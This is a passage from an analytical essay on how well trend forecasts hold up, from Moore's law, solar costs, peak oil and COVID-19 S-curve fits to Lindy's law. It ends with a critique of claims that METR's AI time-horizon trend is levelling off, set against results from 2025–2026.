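| Power per unit of area | 1 | s² |

Until the early 2000s, manufacturers could keep lowering the voltage. But a transistor at low voltage never switches off completely. Lowering its switching voltage by 60 to 100 millivolts lets roughly ten times as much current leak through, and by the mid-2000s the leakage was too great for further cuts. A typical generation shrinks dimensions by a factor of 1.4, so at a fixed voltage each one would have produced twice as much heat from the same area as the last. Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and manufacturers began to put several slower processors on one chip instead.

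Transistor counts kept rising. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. Part of the increase came from bigger chips, but the count per square millimetre still doubled about every 2.8 years, which is slower than before. Software that could split its work into parallel pieces, including AI software, kept getting faster, while programs that had to run one step at a time gained much less.

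### Trends that outlived forecasts of their end

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. People have been announcing the end of this trend, known as Moore's law, ever since. Around 1980 many engineers expected the standard method of printing circuits with light to fail for details smaller than about a micrometre, or a thousandth of a millimetre. Better lenses, shorter wavelengths and new materials allowed it to print far smaller details. In 2005 Moore expected a fundamental limit within 10 to 20 years, and in 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead.

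Moore's law has lasted partly because it is loosely defined. Sood and colleagues point out that people quote doubling times of both 12 and 18 months, which imply a thousandfold and a hundredfold improvement over a decade. By the two-year standard of 1975, more recent claims that the law is dead are partly right, since density now takes longer than that to double. But the people who made such claims were wrong to treat a slower pace, or the end of one method, as the end of progress.

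Solar power is a clearer case of a missed forecast. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world reached that level in 2016 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's successive projections with the real figures. Year after year, the agency expected new installations to level off, but they kept growing. In the agency's defence, its main scenarios assume that governments carry out only the policies they have announced. But the agency also gave too little weight to a feedback loop in which more installations made panels cheaper and cheaper panels attracted more buyers.

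*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. It also reports that experts were too optimistic about nuclear power in the US. For several decades, their cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over a period in which solar panels became some 2,000 times cheaper.

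### Physics, cost and demand

Technologies have stopped improving because they reached a physical limit, because the next improvement cost more than any buyer would pay, or because buyers already had enough. Often more than one of these reasons applies, but one is usually the main cause.

| What levelled off | Level and date | Main reason | Knowledge needed to foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston-engined aircraft | 755 km/h, 1939 | Physical limit | Speed of sound, shape of a propeller |
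| Processor clock speed | About 4 GHz, 2004 | Physical limit | Theory of leakage current |
| Airliner cruising speed | About 900 km/h, around 1960 | Cost | Drag near the speed of sound, fuel prices, fares |
| Crewed jet aircraft | 3,530 km/h, 1976 | Demand | Military plans for satellites and stealth |
| Sharpness of phone screens | About 800 pixels per inch, 2015 | Demand | Resolution of the human eye |

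Airliners could fly faster, as supersonic passenger jets showed before high costs and public opposition held them back. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which makes faster flights more expensive, and most passengers would rather have a cheaper ticket than a shorter flight. Cost also partly limits processor clock speeds. Enthusiasts have run ordinary processors at more than 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium, but this is impractical for a laptop. In 2015, Sony sold a phone with a screen of about 800 pixels per inch, but few people could see the difference, and most phones still have between 400 and 500.

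Physical limits are the easiest to foresee, because scientists may know them decades ahead. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage would not improve as transistors shrank. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that chips would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if the trend continued. Intel still expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz. People can also mistake a real limit on one design for a limit on its successors. Airmen in 1946 had reason to fear that shock waves would shake aircraft like the Swallow to pieces near the speed of sound, but designers got past that speed with thinner wings and stronger engines.

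To predict when rising costs will end a trend, a forecaster has to know how fast the cost of each improvement is rising and what the improvement is worth to buyers. Demand is harder to predict, because it depends on what else becomes available. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a smart engineer and a smart economist could have foreseen the end of the airspeed trend. But the US stealth programme was secret in 1976, so an outside economist would have lacked a crucial fact. In *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*, one member of the crew that set the record said they "never gave it much thought", although Joersz remembered a mechanic predicting that the record would last a long time.

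For AI, cost is the easiest of the three to study, since forecasters know roughly what data centres cost to build. The speed of sound set a limit for propellers, but no known theory gives a maximum for AI ability. Researchers can measure how regularly models improve with more compute and data, but they don't fully understand why, so they cannot calculate where the improvement would stop.

### How long exponential improvement lasts

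An author can support almost any view by picking trends that stopped or trends that didn't. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) instead gathered yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. For each past year, they fitted several formulas to the data available at the time, then compared the forecasts with what happened next.

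Two simple formulas did well. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost, c, falls by the same percentage every year. The other is Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, in which the cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made, x, doubles:

Moore: c = a·e^(−m·t)

Wright: c = b·x^(−w)

Here t is time, and the other letters are constants for each technology. If x grows exponentially at rate g, both formulas give the same falling cost, with w equal to m/g. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar error in the same direction.

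If something held production back, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law. Under Wright's law they would fall more slowly, so opposition that limits the use of a technology would also slow its improvement. The data can't show which law would hold, because they include so few technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially.

Farmer and Lafond made thousands of similar forecasts for 53 technologies. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make forecasting useless. They also worked out how uncertainty grows. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes in cost, the expected squared error is proportional to

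τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate over time, and the second from error in estimating the trend. With five years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the second term is twice the first, so a short record is a poor basis for a long forecast even if the trend never breaks. Technologies that improved faster also had more erratic costs. DNA sequencing costs fell the fastest and were the most volatile.

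These studies show that steady improvement over 10 to 40 years is common, but they don't show how long it usually lasts. Nagy and colleagues included any technology with at least ten years of unbroken data, which favours technologies that survived long enough for somebody to keep records. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power. That is reasonable for a study of how improving technologies behave, but it removes some of the cases in which improvement had stopped or never started. Many of the series also end because data collection stopped. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil price quadrupled and pushed up the cost of making plastics.

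Cost also changes more smoothly than performance. Sood and colleagues tracked the best product on sale in 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries and printers, and found sudden improvements separated by years without change. They tested several forecasting methods on the last five years of data. Forecasting no change gave a median error of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.27 for the logistic curve and 0.45 for the exponential. Their own model, which combines sudden steps with waiting periods, had the lowest error, at 0.20.

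Other comparisons don't favour S-curves either. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) found that S-curves were generally about as accurate as a standard statistical baseline, but had errors around a hundred times larger for a minority of emerging technologies. The data were counts of scientific papers, so the result concerns research activity rather than performance. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

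METR's time-horizon chart resembles Sood and colleagues' data more than the cost data, because it tracks the best AI system available at each date. So some unevenness is normal, and a few months without a new record would be weak evidence of a ceiling.

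## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Forecasters can estimate where a rising trend will level off by fitting an S-curve to the data so far, and the curve usually fits closely. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) argues that the estimate is still unreliable until the data extend past the inflection point, because early growth hardly depends on the ceiling.

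They write the growth of any S-curve as

y′ = k·H(y)·y

where y is the level, k the early growth rate and H(y) a damping term. The damping term equals 1 when y is close to zero, shrinks as y rises and reaches zero at the ceiling, L. For the logistic curve it is 1 − y/L, a straight line, but other processes have damping terms of other shapes. To find L, a forecaster has to know where H reaches zero, and early data cover only levels at which H is close to 1. They pin down k and contain little information about the rest.

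If growth is exactly logistic, three perfect measurements are enough in principle to work out the whole curve, because it has only three unknowns: the early growth rate k, the ceiling L and the date of the inflection point. But real measurements have errors, and the ceiling has little effect on early growth. If the current level is 2% of one possible ceiling and 1% of another twice as high, the growth rate is 98% of k in the first case and 99% in the second. A forecaster would need to know the growth rate to within about 1% to tell the two apart.

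### Curves that match until halfway

Even perfect data may not help, because the process need not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a damping term that stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

The table follows three such curves, all with k = 1 per year and a starting level of 0.01.

| Years | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 |
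|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 11 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 72 |

After three years the curves are exactly equal, so no number of measurements, however precise, could show which one the data came from. Growth is purely exponential up to L/2, which is also the inflection point, so the first sign of damping comes when growth is fastest.

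This damping term is crude and made up, but early data from real processes can fail to reveal a ceiling in a similar way. In Rogers's account of adoption, the early data come entirely from innovators and early adopters, so they can't show whether the majority will behave differently. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, and varied the groups' immunity and incubation periods. The case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged widely.

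### A test with five measurements

Sandberg and colleagues also tested how well a forecaster would do if they correctly assumed a logistic curve. They took five evenly spaced measurements, all before the inflection point, from a curve with growth rate k = 1 and ceiling L = 1. The true values were about 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.27. They added random noise to each value with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is at least as large as the first three values. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts from a range of possible values (the prior) and reweights them using the data.

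Over 500 runs, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the forecaster also had to estimate k, and 1.04 when the forecaster already knew k. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing the underlying process improves the estimate.

However, the test makes the method look better than it is. The prior treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average was 1, the true ceiling. A forecaster who ignored the data and guessed that average would have been exactly right. If the true ceiling had been 10, the method could not have produced an estimate above 2.

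Knowing k also helped less than it appears from the averages. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. If these figures describe the spread between runs, the typical error, combining bias and spread, was 0.18 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. Knowing k removed most of the bias, but because the spread was wider, an individual forecast was typically no more accurate.

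### Why fitted curves bend too soon

S-curves fitted to early data tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same mistake, since the inflection point comes at half the ceiling. In another of Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemics, the estimated inflection date kept getting later as the forecast date did, until the epidemic reached its actual inflection point.

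One cause is that noise has lopsided effects. If the last few measurements fall a little below the exponential trend, the best-fitting curve has a ceiling just above them. If they fall a little above it, the best fit is a plain exponential, which gives no estimate of the ceiling.

Someone who knows nothing about the scale of the ceiling might reasonably assume that the chance of its exceeding c times the current level is 1/c. The median guess is then twice the current level, but there is also a 10% chance that the ceiling is more than ten times the current level. A single fitted curve doesn't show that possibility. A process that follows an S-curve also spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so it is unlikely to be halfway up when observed. Sandberg and colleagues therefore advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless the process meets strong resistance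 early on, in which case the estimate is more likely to be too high.

Forecasters can make the same error without formally fitting a curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline about to flatten even as birth rates kept falling.

### Peak oil

In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert proposed that oil production in any region rises and falls in a bell shape. The total extracted to date then follows an S-curve, with its inflection point at peak production. Hubbert predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. American production did peak in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and the method became famous.

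Forecasters have predicted an imminent world peak ever since. The geologist Colin Campbell, for example, expected it by 2007, but production kept growing. Hubbert's success in the United States did not last either. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) puts 2025 production at a record 13.7 million barrels a day and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026.

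Predictions of oil production have failed even though oil seems ideally suited to an S-curve, with decades of good data and a finite amount in the ground. Some of those predictions used methods other than curve-fitting, but the larger mistake was to treat the ceiling, L, as fixed. Hydraulic fracturing raised it by making shale oil profitable to extract, much as better seed raised the ceiling for hybrid corn in the American South. Older production figures contained no sign of the change in oil extraction.

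### Covid-19

The pandemic prompted many S-curve forecasts that could be checked within months. In *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used data up to 16 June 2020, when the world had recorded 8.04 million cases. They forecast a final total of 14.12 million, 1.75 times the June count, and judged that Brazil, Russia, India, Peru and Indonesia had all passed their point of fastest growth. The world passed 14.12 million cases in July. India was then recording more new cases each day than in June, and its worst wave came the following spring. Sandberg and colleagues note that by September 2021 the world total was at least ten times the forecast.

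A logistic curve that closely fit early COVID-19 data could still miss what came later. *Lessons from the Mainland of China's Epidemic Experience in the First Phase* fitted logistic curves to data from 31 countries up to 13 April 2020, and in every country the curve explained at least 95% of the variation. The curves put the halfway point of each outbreak between 3 March and 18 June 2020, but most of these countries later had much larger waves. *Measuring the worldwide spread of COVID-19 using a comprehensive modeling method* found that logistic fits generally predicted smaller epidemics than a model of how infection passes between people.

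The White House relied on COVID-19 forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. According to IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020), its first forecast, made in March by curve-fitting, was about 81,000 deaths through August, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. Dyer's *Covid-19* (2020) reports that the institute cut its estimate to 60,000 in April and raised it to 134,475 in May. By the end of August, the United States had recorded about 183,000 deaths, more than the top of the original range.

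Some of this error came from policy rather than statistics, because IHME had assumed that every state would keep strict social distancing until at least the end of May, and many did not. IHME also assumed that daily deaths would fall as fast as they had risen. Lohr, in *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April* (2020), calls this reasonable for April, when few countries were past their peak. But deaths in Italy then fell much more slowly than they had risen, so the rise had not shown how the decline would go. In May, IHME added a model of transmission to its curve-fitting.

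A slowdown may not lead to a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled an epidemic in which people enter lockdown at one rate and leave it at another. A strict enough lockdown makes infections peak and decline. A weaker one only slows the exponential growth, which continues until few people are left to infect. The curve bends in both cases. With the middle values of their estimates for Spain, infections double every 1.7 days at first and every 31 days under lockdown.

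Castro and colleagues used Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 to calculate a 26% chance that the existing measures would make cases peak. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April. The forecasts remained wide even when the researchers used error-free artificial data, and adding more days of data did not always narrow them. Similarly, if AI's doubling time rose from four months to eight, the usual charts would visibly bend, but that alone would not be evidence of a ceiling.

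### The case for careful fitting

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, identified 29 growth models that other researchers had recommended and tested them on simulated data for which they knew the true process. They could usually narrow the choice to a class of models, but picking the best one was harder, and a model's fit to past data was a poor guide. They therefore combined the forecasts of several models, which tended to do better than the individual ones. An average can still be too low if every model in it has the same bias.

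The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes the strongest case for S-curves, based on 15,000 to 20,000 fits over 22 years. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) restricts them to things that multiply and compete for a limited resource, such as a product in a market of a given size. He also accepts that fitted curves flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, a forecast made this way of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years.

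Modis and Alain Debecker also simulated tens of thousands of fits to work out how large the errors should be. If the data cover half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling should be accurate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. By that standard, the Nobel forecast was within the expected error. In *Forecasting*, a long review of forecasting methods (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), Modis offers the resulting tables as an answer to people who trust no estimate made before the midpoint.

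The tables are useful for showing how noise affects data from a true logistic curve, but they don't cover cases where the damping term has another shape. To use them, a forecaster also needs to know how much of the curve the data cover, and anyone who knew that could work out the ceiling without a table.

In 2007 Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and the two forecasts differed dramatically. Modis preferred the cumulative curve and thought Microsoft's market "could well be half full at present". By the company's 2025 financial year, its annual revenue had grown about 5.5-fold, or 3.6-fold after inflation.

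Modis had allowed that Microsoft might change so much that it became, in effect, a different species, and its move into cloud computing could count as such a change. He says that S-curve forecasts hold only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred while the data accumulated. The forecasts therefore don't cover a first serious wave of public opposition to a technology. The condition is sensible, but it makes a failed forecast easy to excuse.

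### What does help

Understanding the mechanism behind growth helps most in predicting where it will slow. In the simplest model of an epidemic, new infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each patient infects at the outset. That share is 33% if R₀ is 1.5 and 67% if R₀ is 3. Doctors can estimate R₀ from contact tracing before the curve bends, though early estimates for a new disease are rough.

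Knowing the ceiling independently of the growth data also narrows the forecast. For example, no more than 100% of firms can adopt AI, although the true ceiling may be lower. Under one rule of thumb from the pandemic, logistic forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that the paper that proposed this rule badly underestimated the ceilings of real outbreaks, so the rule is safe only if the ceiling is known independently.

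Data from beyond the inflection point also help, because the level there depends strongly on the ceiling, L, and hardly at all on the growth rate, k. These data are less useful if the curve isn't symmetrical. Sandberg and colleagues show S-curves that match until the inflection point and then approach different ceilings.

AI capability has no known maximum, so an S-curve fitted to AI time horizons has little besides the data themselves to fix its ceiling.

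### How long does an unexplained trend last?

A forecaster who knows neither the mechanism nor the ceiling can still use a trend's age to estimate how long it will last. In 1969 the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As Caves (2000) recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Gott reasoned that the date of his visit was not special, so it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall would have three-quarters of its life left, or 24 years, and at the end it would have one quarter left, or two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

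The general rule follows from the same assumption. If the present is a random point in the life of a trend, the chance that at least a fraction X of its life has passed is 1 − X. For a trend that is t years old to end within the next s years, at least t/(t + s) of its life must already have passed, so

chance of ending within s years = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

The median forecast is that the trend will continue for as long as it has already lasted. This rule, often called Lindy's law, applies to time the same assumption that puts the median ceiling at twice the current level.

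In May 2026 Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He dated the trend to 2019, which made it seven years old, and calculated a 2/(7 + 2) = 22% chance that it would end within two years. The median forecast was another seven years. The range around that median is very wide, with a 10% chance that the trend ends within about nine months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than another 63 years.

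The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. Other starting points are as easy to defend:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's alternative | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
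| 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model | 2 years | 50% |

It is also unclear what counts as the end of a trend. Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape", and a trend can change shape by speeding up. If the doubling time of AI's time horizon has fallen from seven months to 3.6, the old trend has ended in faster growth rather than the slowdown that sceptics expected.

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects the argument behind Gott's rule. A random moment is as likely to fall in the first half of something's life as in the second, but once observers learn its age, their forecast should depend on what they know about how long such things last. By Gott's rule, a woman who has just turned 50 has a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In 1999 Caves listed the dogs of colleagues and students, and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of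 the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. By Gott's rule, the six bets had a combined expected value of $3,000 for him, but he declined. All six dogs had died by 2008.

Caves (2008), in a second paper titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, also worked out when the rule is correct. Let Π(t) be the chance, judged beforehand, that something lasts at least t years. Once it has reached age t, the chance that it lasts another s years is

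Π(t + s)/Π(t)

This equals Gott's t/(t + s) for every t and s only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t. That assumption is reasonable when nothing is known about the timescale, but bad for dogs, whose usual lifespan is known. The assumption also implies that the risk of ending falls with age. The chance of ending within the next year is 33% for a two-year-old trend and 12.5% for a seven-year-old one. This pattern doesn't fit radioactive atoms, whose risk of decay is constant, or dogs, whose risk of death rises with age.

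Some of AI's inputs have identifiable timescales, such as the time it takes to build a data centre. Rapid growth in spending might also shorten the trend's expected remaining life each year, instead of lengthening it as Lindy's law predicts, because it brings AI companies closer to the most that investors can pay. Alexander agrees that a model of the inputs is better than Lindy's law, and offers the law only to people who distrust such models. Used that way, the law puts a burden of proof on anyone who claims that the curve is about to bend. But it gives little support for extrapolating far ahead, because by the same formula a seven-year-old trend has only a 41% chance of lasting another ten years.

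## Whether AI capability has begun to level off

Scores on a benchmark, or standard test, that runs from 0 to 100% have to flatten near the top, and they trace a whole S-curve even if ability rises steadily. Suppose that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between its ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the logistic curve with ability in place of time. Designers of school exams use similar formulas. The table shows a series of models taking a test in which every question is equally hard. The models' ability rises by one unit every six months.

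| Months | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 6 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 12 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 18 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 24 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 30 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

Ability rises at a constant pace, yet the score seems to take off in the first half of the period and stall in the second. If ability accelerated, the score would level off sooner. Researchers call a test saturated once the best models score near the top, so saturation is a property of the test rather than the technology.

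### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon has no fixed upper limit, but METR can measure it only up to the length of the longest tasks it has collected and timed.

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. METR then runs each model six times on every task. Software scores the runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

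The last step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if a model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is half an hour and its 50% horizon is two hours, halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale.

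A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not how long a model can work alone, and a model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for newcomers to a project, such as freelancers, and somebody who already knew the code would usually be faster.

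The method estimates a model's horizon without using its release date, so it does not force horizons to grow exponentially over time. Nguyen and Fithian criticise the method in other respects, but they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

The most detailed case that capability is levelling off comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the February preprint of the ICML position paper. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. METR had tried a similar curve in its original paper and placed the inflection point far in the future.

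Ge and colleagues also offered a reason for a slowdown. In their account, developers at first made rapid progress by training larger models on more data, until the cost became prohibitive. A second technology then took over. Since OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason step by step before they answer. The horizon, h, is a product of the two:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

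Here b is the base model's capability and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason in this way. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the fitted version, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The projected horizon stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens.

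With the same 15 models, one formula put the final inflection point in June 2025 and the other put it in June 2026. A one-year difference is large for a technology whose horizon was doubling at least every seven months.

### Why a product of S-curves can look exponential

Ge and colleagues back up their model with a theorem about k technologies that multiply together. Let σ be a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and an early growth rate of 1, let x be time, and let the inflection points come at regular intervals of d, where d is at least 2:

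f(x) = σ(x − d)·σ(x − 2d)·…·σ(x − kd)

They prove that f goes through three phases:

| Time | Size of f |
|---|---|
| Before 0 | Between one-fifth of e^(kx − d·k(k+1)/2) and the whole of it |
| Between 0 and kd | Roughly e^(−(d/2)·(k − x/d)²) |
| After kd | Between 1/4 and 1 |

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. A technology far below its ceiling contributes a rate of 1, and one at its ceiling contributes nothing, so the total is roughly the number of technologies that still have room to improve. With three technologies and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14. Progress continues until the last technology reaches its ceiling, but it slows as each one levels off.

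This pattern doesn't match METR's chart, where the line on a logarithmic scale became steeper. If base models and reasoning had both been improving from the start, the line should have bent downwards when base models began to flatten. The fitted model can reproduce the steeper line because its reasoning component starts only in 2024, and a technology that arrives late adds to the growth rate. But then future growth depends on whether more technologies arrive, as it did when jets replaced propellers, and the theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies. Ge and colleagues accept that only people who know the field can judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

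### Why the better fit is weak evidence

The plain S-curve fits METR's data with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The data are in minutes, so the typical error is about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

This comparison gives the S-curve an advantage. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so that a doubling from two seconds to four counts as much as one from one hour to two. When errors are measured in raw minutes, the last few models largely decide the result, because the early models' horizons were so short that any reasonable curve comes within a few minutes of them. The S-curve also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two. Both errors were calculated on the data used for fitting, so neither measures how well the curves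 forecast.

Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair, and another of their results shows how unfair it is. They also fitted a version of their product model that uses exponentials instead of S-curves. This version includes METR's exponential as a special case (when γ₂ is close to zero), so it should fit at least as well. Yet its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. The shape of the curve can't explain that gap, so it must come from the method of fitting.

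### What happened next

Later models are a better test. The plain S-curve's ceiling is twice its level at the fitted inflection point. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, two months after that point, so the curve must level off below about five hours. The product model's ceiling is harder to estimate. If that model followed a seven-month doubling from GPT-5 until July 2026, it would have reached nearly seven hours by then, and its ceiling would be perhaps twice that.

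| METR's result published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At or beyond 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement |
| November 2026 | Leading models | About 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, so even the low end was above the plain S-curve's ceiling. By November the horizon had also passed my rough ceiling for the product model and was about three times as high.

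METR expanded its task set in January 2026, but this doesn't explain the rise. When METR re-estimated 14 models on the new set, most results stayed within the old margins of error, and the long-run doubling time was 196 days.

The year's results also exceeded the forecasts of people who expected fast progress. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

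Ge and colleagues did not present their curves as firm forecasts, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They could attribute the gains since then to a new breakthrough. That would fit their general claim that exponential growth requires continuing breakthroughs, but it would make the claim hard to test, because any gain beyond a predicted ceiling would count as evidence of a breakthrough.

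### The evidence of acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether AI capability had begun to level off by testing how well eight curves predicted later results. It used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of each series, compared its predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more result to the data used for fitting and repeated the process.

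On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted progress on those three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. These results support Ge and colleagues' view of reasoning as a separate technology, but not their forecast that progress in reasoning would soon flatten.

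None of the study's eight curves was an S-curve. Six allowed only for a constant or accelerating pace, and only the two that joined or compared separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it did not directly compare acceleration with an approaching ceiling.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

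Reinforcement learning is also a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of a fixed budget gets a fifty-fold increase that it can't repeat. This is a better argument than a fitted curve because it identifies what would run out. But the slowdown had not appeared in METR's trend by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's assessment, progress inside Anthropic had also sped up, to between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier rate.

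### Shorter horizons on real work

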